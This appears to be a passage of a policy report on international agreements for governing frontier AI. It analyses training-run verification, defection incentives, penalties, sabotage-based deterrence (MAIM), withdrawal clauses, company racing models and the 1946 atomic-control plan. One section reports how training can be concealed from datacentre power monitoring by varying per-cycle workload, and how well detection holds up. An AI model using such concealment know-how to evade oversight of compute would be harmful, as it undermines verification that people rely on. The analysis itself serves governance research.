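The size of the site inspectors need to find depends on what the agreement forbids. Parshall calculates that training a model with 10^27 operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s, and that only around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that many. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 operations. By simple proportion, breaking that limit over the same period would take only about 20 H100s. A stricter limit may be safer if members obey it, but it is much harder to verify.

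#### Training runs

At a known data centre, inspectors need to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. During training, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, usually about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a test for this rhythm that uses a meter outside the operator's control. On simulated data, the test identified at least 96% of unconcealed training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

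The best method of concealment that Kimpson and colleagues tried, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a whole day, their test still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training with this much variation needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. They have not yet tried the test on measurements from a real data centre, and other computing with a similar rhythm can also set it off.

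If the test works in practice, detection at declared sites could be far faster than Gan's example requires. But the day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so inspectors who used it daily at 1,000 honest sites would expect about one false alarm a day. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but members would need a second check before they restarted a race, which would leave them less time to respond.

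### How much the first defector gains

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares two ways of using chips with built-in controls. In a verification-based agreement, the chips provide evidence of how they have been used, and states respond to violations themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and the rules change only if all or most members approve.

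The comparison uses a simple model in which keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth V, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a chance d of ending in catastrophe, and the first defector would win with probability p if there were no catastrophe, defecting is worth V(1 − d)p. With V = 1.5 and d = 10%, a state gains by defecting only if p is above 74%. If V is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, so even a small head start would make defecting worthwhile. Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe probably makes the agreement look more stable than it is, because a state that would survive defeat has less to fear from racing.

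A ruleset-based agreement can be less stable than a verification-based one, even though its members cannot simply abandon the rules. A state that secretly found a way around the controls could race while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Suppose this gave it an 85% chance of winning, while early detection under a verification-based agreement would limit a defector's chance to 60%. With V = 1.5 and d = 10%, defection would be worth about 1.15 under the ruleset and 0.81 under verification, so only the ruleset-based agreement would fail.

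Verification-based agreements should therefore be more stable in most circumstances, according to the paper. But under these agreements every member keeps large amounts of unrestricted computing power and could begin a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. A ruleset would be better if breaking the rules for even a few hours could give a state a decisive advantage, since rivals would have no time to respond.

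A joint frontier laboratory would also have to limit what a departing member takes with it. It could keep its models on controlled chips that block their transfer to uncontrolled chips, but it could not contain what its researchers remember.

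## Making the penalty for leaving credible

When inspectors detect a breakout or a member announces that it is leaving, the other members must decide how to respond. A penalty deters only if each member believes the others would impose it, and most penalties also hurt the states that impose them.

A penalty for leaving can be small if it is certain to take effect before the race is over. A later penalty must be much larger, because a state that had won the race with superintelligence could ignore it. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a safe win is worth 1. A state that considers losing control of AI as bad as a safe win is good gains only 0.07 by breaking a mutual pause with an equally capable rival, so any larger penalty would remove the temptation if it were certain. If the other states could penalize it only when it lost the race, which happens about 18% of the time, the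 penalty would have to be about 0.4.

### What the other members can do

| Penalty | Who pays | How fast it works | Would the others carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming the race | Everyone | Weeks or months | Only if they prefer racing to waiting |
| Ending access to shared models and computing | Mainly the leaver | Almost at once, if the body hosts them | Yes, since this frees computing time for them |
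| Stopping chip exports | The leaver and the chip makers | Months or years | Probably, if all the suppliers agree |
| Trade measures | Both sides | Months or years | Less likely against a large trading partner |
| Disabling the leaver's AI projects | Both sides, if it leads to war | Possibly fast | Doubtful against a nuclear power |

Ending access is the most credible of these penalties, but it works best on members that depend on the shared laboratory. The United States and China have their own large data centres, so they would lose the least. Any member that already held copies of the shared models could keep using them.

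A chip embargo leaves existing chips running, so its effect builds slowly. If computing power doubles every six months, a member that gets no new chips falls to half its rivals' level after six months and to a quarter after a year. The embargo may take effect too late if the member is already close to a decisive advance.

The threat to resume racing is credible if, as Gan puts it, recovering a strategic position is worth the extra cost and risk. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the danger of racing would not deter a breakout once a race is under way and each side expects the other to deploy its system soon.

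An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that whoever deploys first has a 30% chance of causing a disaster worth −10 to each side, and that a safe deployment is worth 1 to the side that deploys first and 0 to the other. Deploying first is then worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, and letting the rival do so is worth −3. Deploying first is better by 0.7, and the difference would be the same if the disaster were worth −1,000, because it is equally likely whichever side deploys first.

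*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a different result because, in its model, a state that pauses can still win, and would then win safely. Pausing lowers the chance of disaster, so the prospect of a sufficiently terrible disaster deters states from racing. Tan's conclusion fits a state that believes it cannot win unless it hurries.

Tan finds two remedies: giving the loser a share of the prize, and penalizing whoever deploys an unsafe system by an amount equal to the total damage to both sides. Nobody could collect that penalty after an existential disaster, but Tan argues that it would still deter developers because they cannot know how badly their systems might fail. Members of a shared body could apply the same idea by depositing money or computing power in advance and forfeiting it if they left.

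### Punishments that members would rather cancel

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, the threat to race forever after one act of cheating can deter two patient states. But once the punishment has begun and each is getting 2 a year, the cheater can propose that they return to cooperating, which gives them 3 each. The other state would gain by accepting, so a government that expects to be forgiven has little to fear from cheating.

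Barrett's condition that the punishers must not prefer to renegotiate, known as renegotiation-proofness, rules out such a threat. Two states can meet it if the cheat makes amends:

1. In the first year, A cheats and gets 4, while B gets 1.
2. In the second year, A holds back while B races, so A gets 1 and B gets 4.
3. From the third year on, both hold back and get 3 each.

B does not want to cancel the second year's punishment, because B gets 4 that year instead of 3. A gains 1 in the first year by cheating and loses 2 in the second, so cheating leaves A no better off if it values each year at least half as much as the one before. If A is that patient, it also does better to accept the punishment than to refuse it and face it again a year later.

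This method fails in large groups. If nine states in the ten-state example punish a cheat by stopping their contributions while it contributes alone, each of the nine gets 1. Each would get 7.5 by forgiving the cheat, so they will forgive it. In a coalition of three, the two punishers get 1 each, compared with 0.5 if they forgive. This is why Barrett's condition allows no more than three states to cooperate fully in that example.

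A shared research body can improve on these numbers by choosing penalties that benefit the other members. It could divide a suspended member's computing time among them while the suspended member kept paying its subscription. But this only works if the violator accepts the penalty. A state that has just gained a large lead may prefer to keep racing, and one that expects to win outright won't be deterred by penalties in later years. Such penalties therefore suit small violations better than a serious breakout.

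### What a good compliance record means

States obey most of their treaties most of the time, although few treaties have strong penalties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that violations usually result from ambiguous rules, a lack of means to comply, or the time compliance takes, rather than from deliberate cheating. Sanctions are expensive and governments rarely use them, so the Chayeses recommended openness, help with compliance and discussion of disputes instead. Political scientists call this view the managerial school.

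In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is often high because treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty's depth, in their terms, is the size of the change it requires. A deeper treaty brings larger joint gains but usually also a stronger temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. If a government could gain 1 by breaking a shallow agreement and 3 by breaking a deep one, a penalty of 2 would deter it from breaking the shallow agreement but not the deep one.

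By this reasoning, even perfect compliance in a network of AI safety institutes would be weak evidence of how the same governments would behave in a sole-developer body. The managerial school could still be right, however, because a treaty that changes little at first may build the habits and institutions that a more demanding one needs.

Some AI violations would be accidental, as the managerial school describes. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that its abilities can grow considerably after training. A laboratory could therefore break a capability limit by accident, and a severe automatic penalty would give it a reason to hide the mistake. But a state that broke the limit deliberately could also call it an accident and gain time while the others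 discussed it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most drastic penalty would be to disable a rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the argument at greater length:

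1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals and might even defeat their nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully.
3. The most plausible route to such power is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. This could also end with nobody in control.
4. Rival governments would notice the danger, and they are able to disrupt today's AI projects.
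5. They would therefore do so before the project succeeded, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to act before a project is complete, rather than to retaliate after an attack, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja infer that MAIM does not need a guaranteed second strike, or even certainty about who carried out the sabotage.

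#### How the threat could support a shared body

The threat of disruption makes leaving less attractive, even if the disruption might fail. In the last section's example from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, defecting was worth about 1.15 to a state with an 85% chance of winning, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. If the other states had even a 13% chance of stopping the defector's project, and a stopped project was worth nothing, defecting would no longer be the better choice. If victory was worth 2 instead of 1.5, they would need a 35% chance.

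Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still slow the state down, make it spend heavily on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. A shared body offers a better answer, because a member that gives up its national programme keeps its part in the joint one and would lose that part by breaking out.

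Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to lead towards cooperation, because wary rivals will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. MIRI sees using threats to obtain inspections as circular, because states cannot credibly threaten to disrupt a dangerous project if they need inspections to detect it. They would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. A body that began with voluntary inspections could avoid this problem, but only if its members already wanted to join.

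#### Where to draw the line

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. An intelligence recursion is harder to identify. AI already helps with AI research, and MIRI expects that help to grow smoothly, so a state could approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify a response. MIRI also fears that the final stage could be too fast for rivals to act.

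Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They add that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity, but not automated research inside a laboratory.

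AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than supporters of MAIM admit. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but regard this as a danger of any race to superintelligence. That is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not make the threat a more reliable way to enforce an agreement.

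MIRI would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Inspectors can see these more easily, and there would be more time to respond. A sole-developer body already requires a line of this kind. However, an early line also blocks some useful and harmless work.

#### Hidden projects and failed sabotage

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. In exercises where participants played the American and Chinese governments, each side often sabotaged the other's projects, but both kept advancing more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. If delay is not enough to deter a state, others would have to threaten wider attacks, which are more likely to lead to war.

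Better security would have a similar effect. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to covert interference, only military threats would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt each other's projects. It is hard to see how a shared laboratory could aim for that level, especially when companies and governments have their own reasons to improve security.

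#### Escalation and pressure to strike first

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take that risk again if its rival was visibly heading for a decisive advantage.

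If governments did take the threat seriously, uncertainty about the threshold could push them to act early. The threatened side would also have reason to hurry, since superintelligence might let it block the attack. Rehman and colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja hope to reduce this pressure with an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly serious steps that gives the other side chances to back down. A state that discovers a breakout late will not have time to work through those steps.

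Mazarr recommends almost the opposite policy, in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and each disperses and protects its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience. But Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many uneven steps over a long period, with no single moment that would give one state control over the rest. If he is right, a state could survive failing to stop a rival's project and would not need to threaten war over it. If a short period of recursive self-improvement could settle the contest, protecting data centres would not preserve the balance of power.

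Membership also determines whom the threat protects. A joint laboratory that included only the United States and its allies might look to China exactly like the projects that MAIM would disrupt, whereas one that included both countries would not look like a bid by either to dominate the other. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that the decisive threshold will probably be recognisable only in hindsight, and therefore proposes a shared programme under multilateral oversight. Such a programme removes some of the fear that could lead to a first strike, if the rivals most likely to strike belong to it.

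### Suspending the rules and leaving

Because harsh penalties can discourage states from joining, many treaties also provide a legal way out. An escape clause lets a member suspend an obligation temporarily, while a withdrawal clause lets it leave the treaty.

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner's 2001 paper *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* studies escape clauses in trade agreements. Governments sign such agreements without knowing when they will face strong domestic pressure to protect an industry. An escape clause lets them give in for a while and then return to the agreement's terms. Using it must carry a penalty, or governments would use it all the time, but the penalty must be small enough that they would rather use the clause than break the agreement.

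Suppose that ignoring an obligation for a year is usually worth 1 to a government, but is worth 3 in a crisis. If the penalty for suspending the obligation is 2, the government will suspend it only in a crisis. An AI body could allow suspensions of obligations to contribute money, staff or computing time, which a member can make up later. Suspensions would work badly for limits on development, because a year of unrestricted research produces knowledge that the member keeps after it returns.

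Barbara Koremenos's 2001 article *Loosening the Ties that Bind* examines agreements that states make for a fixed period while they learn how the gains will be divided. Its main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years and which its members extended indefinitely in 1995. A trial period could reassure states that do not know whom joint AI research will help most. But if members expect the agreement to end on a certain date, the fear of losing future cooperation no longer deters cheating near the end. An AI body would be safer if its rules continued unless members voted to change them.

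In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued that the right to withdraw can make states more willing to join and to accept demanding terms, because it insures them against bad surprises. A state might see an 80% chance that membership will be worth 2 to it and a 20% chance that it will be worth −10. If it could never leave, membership would be worth −0.4 on average, so it would stay out. If it could leave without any loss, the average would rise to 1.6, so it would join, and it would remain a member if membership turned out to be worth 2.

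This insurance helps the other members if the bad surprise is, say, a subscription that has become too expensive, but it harms them if one member has made a discovery and now expects to win a race. An easy exit then lets that member collect the benefits of joint research until racing alone becomes more attractive.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a member to give three months' notice and explain the extraordinary events that justify leaving. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and revived it in 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The notice alerted other governments and gave them time to negotiate, but it did not stop the weapons programme.

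Advance notice of withdrawal is useful if the departing member keeps obeying the rules and admitting inspectors until it leaves, and if the others can restart their own programmes in the meantime. It is nearly useless if the member has already begun racing in secret. If the body cut off access to new findings as soon as it received notice, a member that planned to race would delay giving notice until it had learned everything it wanted.

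## Companies as a second set of players

A government can intend to keep an agreement and still break it because the companies on its territory won't cooperate. Private companies hold most frontier models, own most of the advanced chips and employ most of the researchers a shared body would need. A government that joins such a body therefore also has to reach an agreement with its own companies.

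### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. A government bargains with other governments at one table and with its own legislature, agencies and interest groups at the other. A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would win approval at home. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

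Groups at home can reject an international agreement without a vote. If a government in debt promises its lenders to cut spending and the labour unions refuse to cooperate, Putnam counts the agreement as rejected at home. AI companies could do the same by refusing to lend staff or open their data centres. Undemocratic governments also need approval at home, as in 1930, when the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty.

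Suppose the United States and China are dividing computing time in a shared body. Congress would accept any American share of at least 40%, and Beijing would accept any Chinese share of at least 35%, so an American share between 40% and 65% would be acceptable to both. If American companies persuade Congress to insist on 55%, the range shrinks to between 55% and 65%, which helps the American negotiators. If the companies push the minimum to 70%, no deal is possible.

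Lobbying can therefore improve a government's bargaining position, but too much of it can destroy the agreement. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. An American negotiator could likewise say that an AI agreement has to satisfy AI companies and their allies in Congress.

A government may also find after signing that it cannot do what it promised. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from deliberate cheating. In the 1960s, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports, and Congress then refused to approve the change. In AI, a secret training run at a private company would look the same to foreign inspectors whether the government had ordered it or failed to notice it. A government could encourage a breakout and blame the company.

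According to Putnam, when the burdens of an agreement fall on a few groups, those groups have special influence over whether it is approved. He also argues that self-sufficient countries such as the United States have smaller win-sets, meaning that fewer possible agreements would win approval at home, because they lose less if talks fail. Both effects make it harder to get the United States to join a strict AI body.

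But domestic disagreement can also help a deal. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to free its oil prices. Inside each government, a powerful minority already wanted what foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped it win the argument at home. AI companies are divided too. Willison, an AI blogger, noticed that Anthropic had not signed a letter from other companies in support of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Foreign governments that press for limits on AI might therefore find allies inside the industry. A treaty could also offer companies something their own government cannot, such as chip sales in another member's market.

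### When two companies would slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a company at full speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

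Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. Under racing, both companies always go at full speed. Under pacing, companies that are level advance only as fast as safety does, and if one falls behind, it hurries to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait.

This example uses invented numbers. A year at full speed raises a company's profits by 20% and cuts its rival's by 10%. Safety advances half as fast as a racing company's AI, and both companies discount future profits at 30% a year. The risk of disaster does not depend on how far AI is ahead of safety.

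| Annual risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Stable pattern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing | Racing together earns more than pacing together |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing | Pacing together earns more, but slowing down alone does not pay |
| Above 10% | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing |

The boundaries come from comparing lost growth with avoided risk. When both companies race, profits grow by 20% − 10% = 10% a year. Pacing halves this, so each company loses 5 percentage points of growth. That is worthwhile only if it avoids a risk of at least 5% a year. A leader that slows down alone loses 10 points, half of its own 20%, so slowing down is worthwhile only if it avoids a risk of at least 10% a year.

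In the middle region, the companies are in something like a stag hunt. At a risk of 8%, a company is worth 4 times its current annual profit if both companies pace and about 3.6 times if both race.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced three-quarters as fast as a racing company, the boundaries would fall to 2.5% and 5%, because companies would give up less growth by waiting for it. A higher risk also favours pacing. Patience favours it too if the risk grows as AI moves further ahead of safety, because patient companies give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

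This is more encouraging for a joint safety laboratory than Stafford and colleagues' finding that partial progress on safety can make rivals bolder. But if companies start far ahead of safety, they keep racing even under the pacing pattern, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A laboratory that starts late may therefore do little to slow them.

Restraint is harder when companies see each other's progress only once a new model goes on sale, because a company can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With an annual risk of 6% in the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can last only if companies release their models within about ten months of building them. At 8%, the limit is about three and a half years. With any delay, racing is also a possible outcome at every level of risk.

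Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could report on models before release. A shared body could employ these evaluators. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness could increase the danger, but each team made only one decision and could not punish a rival for speeding up.

### More companies, less safety

Restraint becomes even harder with more than two companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies in the model grows, each shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises the chance of disaster.

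When there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI is, on average, bad for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that they do this because "other firms are racing". A disaster would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so each would rather build AGI than let a rival do so, as in Tan's argument about deploying first.

This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, so their support can be both sincere and self-interested.

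The effect of a shared body depends largely on whether it reduces the number of competitors. Merging several laboratories would do so, but creating a new joint frontier laboratory might add one. Still, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve the outcome, partly because private rivals become more careful in response. Giving companies more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer when there are few companies. Giving free computing time to a crowded field could therefore do harm.

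Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint would achieve. If three laboratories race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three observed a common limit on research, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If only one observed the limit, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

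The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment. If Gan starts from 25% instead, a common limit lowers it to about 4%, a smaller but still large gain. In either case, a shared body that recruited one safety-minded company and left its rivals alone would probably achieve little.

### When rivals gain from pooling research

Companies sometimes pool research even when there is no disaster to avoid. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin studied this in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In their model, research lowers a company's production costs, and part of the benefit, called the spillover, reaches its rival for free.

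If the spillover is below one half, each company's research makes the other less competitive, so companies that set their research budgets together do less research than they would separately. If the spillover is above one half, each company's research helps the other, so setting budgets together leads to more research.

In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992), Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang extended the analysis by distinguishing between sharing findings and setting budgets together. The table below illustrates the difference using d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas and a spillover of 20%. Two companies start with production costs of 100 per unit. The price is 200 minus the total number of units they sell, and a company spends x² on research to lower its own unit costs by x.

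| Arrangement | Fall in each company's production costs | Each company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate findings and budgets | 31.6 | 1,231 |
| Separate findings, joint budgets | 19.0 | 1,323 |
| Shared findings, separate budgets | 28.6 | 1,633 |
| Shared findings and joint budgets | 80.0 | 2,000 |

Sharing findings while keeping separate budgets slows research a little, because each company hesitates to pay for discoveries that help its rival just as much. Sharing both findings and budgets produces by far the most research. Economists usually consider this the main advantage of joint ventures, but in a dangerous AI race it could be a drawback. A joint frontier laboratory with a common budget might advance faster than its members would separately, unless its charter limited its speed.

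Gan finds that sharing research could by itself end the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

The companies in the table are also identical, and neither can win the whole market by making a discovery first. A leading company that expects to win the whole market has much more to lose by sharing.

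### Statements, lawsuits and investors in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the United States government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called for pacing in September, and that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support.

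Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up the mood as a belief that a slowdown might be needed but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Companies in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model would believe this. But endorsing a future slowdown requires little of a company, so one that intended to cheat could endorse it too. Critics also suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

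The statement may still have widened the range of agreements Washington could sign. A week later, Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited it when he called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). When company insiders ask for limits, it is harder for other politicians to dismiss those limits as hostile to the industry.

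The agreement that followed was much weaker. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". Gan points out that the accord includes no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, even if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because the laboratories would race faster.

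Investors add to the pressure for speed. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic outlined a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and investors who expect rapid growth may sell them if the company slows down. Private companies face this pressure too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the company's share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

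Competition law is a further obstacle. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had warned that fear of antitrust action could deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation was clearly beneficial, and surveyed possible legal protections. Under the rule of reason, American authorities weigh a qualifying research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. A joint safety laboratory should pass this test more easily than an agreement to slow down. Competition authorities fear the outcome shown in the joint-venture table, where companies that set budgets together without sharing findings do less research and earn more.

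### Ways to bind companies

Contracts are the simplest way to involve companies. A shared body could pay for computing time, access to models or the work of company researchers, and courts could enforce the terms. Contracts would suit a joint safety laboratory, which needs access but does not need companies to stop racing. Companies would be more willing to grant access if their rivals had to do the same.

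Governments could limit the speed of AI development by requiring every company to hold a licence for large training runs. No domestic company would then fall behind another by obeying. The requirement would also reduce the antitrust problem, since companies that follow a law are not making a private agreement. But a company could move its work abroad unless the other members imposed similar conditions and controlled the supply of chips.

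Subsidies could make restraint worthwhile for companies that think the danger is small. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that faces a 2% annual risk is worth about 4.5 times its annual profit if it races and 4 times if it paces. A subsidy of about 14% of profits, paid for as long as the company kept pacing, would close the gap if rivals could respond to cheating at once. Governments might struggle to justify subsidizing some of the world's most valuable companies.

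Companies could instead agree to share the winnings. In Gan's main example, the winner of the race gets half of the industry's final value. If that share fell to a quarter, racing laboratories would cut research from 50% to about 8% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. A shared body could hold part of each company's future profits and divide it among its members. Courts could enforce these promises too, although a company that controlled a sufficiently powerful AI might no longer fear them.

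Governments could also compel companies to hand over their models and data centres. They would find it harder to compel researchers, who could resign, work less hard or move to a country outside the agreement. A takeover would also impose large losses on a few powerful companies, the kind of group that Putnam expects to fight hardest. A sole-developer body would still need compulsion or strict licences in every member state with frontier developers, because a single company that kept racing could put its home government in breach of the agreement.

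## Attempts to share control of nuclear and biological weapons technology

In 1946 the United States government owned the world's only atomic bombs and the plants that made their material, so it could offer to share them without first persuading private owners. It made that offer in June, and the Soviet Union refused. The American plan would have given all dangerous nuclear work to one international authority and banned it everywhere else, which makes it the closest precedent for a sole-developer design in AI.

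### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The plan began with five consultants to the State Department, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons. Historians call the report the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who led the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

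A plant that makes fuel for power stations can do much the same work as one that makes bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with the product. Guarding a single uranium separation plant would take about 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, which the consultants thought Americans would resent as much as anyone. Talented people would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research themselves would fail to recognise new ways of cheating.

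The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, separation plants and large reactors, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use small research reactors and, under licence, generate power from "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be hard to turn into bombs. Any uranium mine outside the Authority would break the rules, so an inspector who found one would no longer need to ask what it was for.

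A sole-developer AI body would simplify inspection in the same way, since any large training run outside it would be a violation. But the consultants' plan relied on uranium being indispensable and fairly rare. They admitted that control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. AI chips are scarce too, but millions are already in ordinary commercial use, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

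The consultants also thought that a country might one day seize the Authority's plants on its territory, and that no international guard could stop it. They wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among the major countries, so that if one country seized its share, the others could do the same. This would have reduced the gain from a breakout but also made a breakout faster. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, later estimated that a country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized a working plant.

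A balance of nuclear plants between countries is more reassuring than a balance of AI facilities would be. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which making AI more capable stops being useful. If two countries seized their shares of a joint AI laboratory, the one that used its share better might keep pulling ahead.

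### Who gives up what first

The Authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants and finally research on explosives. The United States would release its knowledge in matching stages, with the bomb's design last. Acheson's committee accepted that sharing even the theory needed for the negotiations might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened, and it left the date for stopping to later negotiation.

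This sequence could reassure American readers, because if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have its plants and, as the consultants put it, be "in a favorable position". The Soviet Union, however, would have to open its territory to geologists while the United States kept the bomb. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, said that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium deposits, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.

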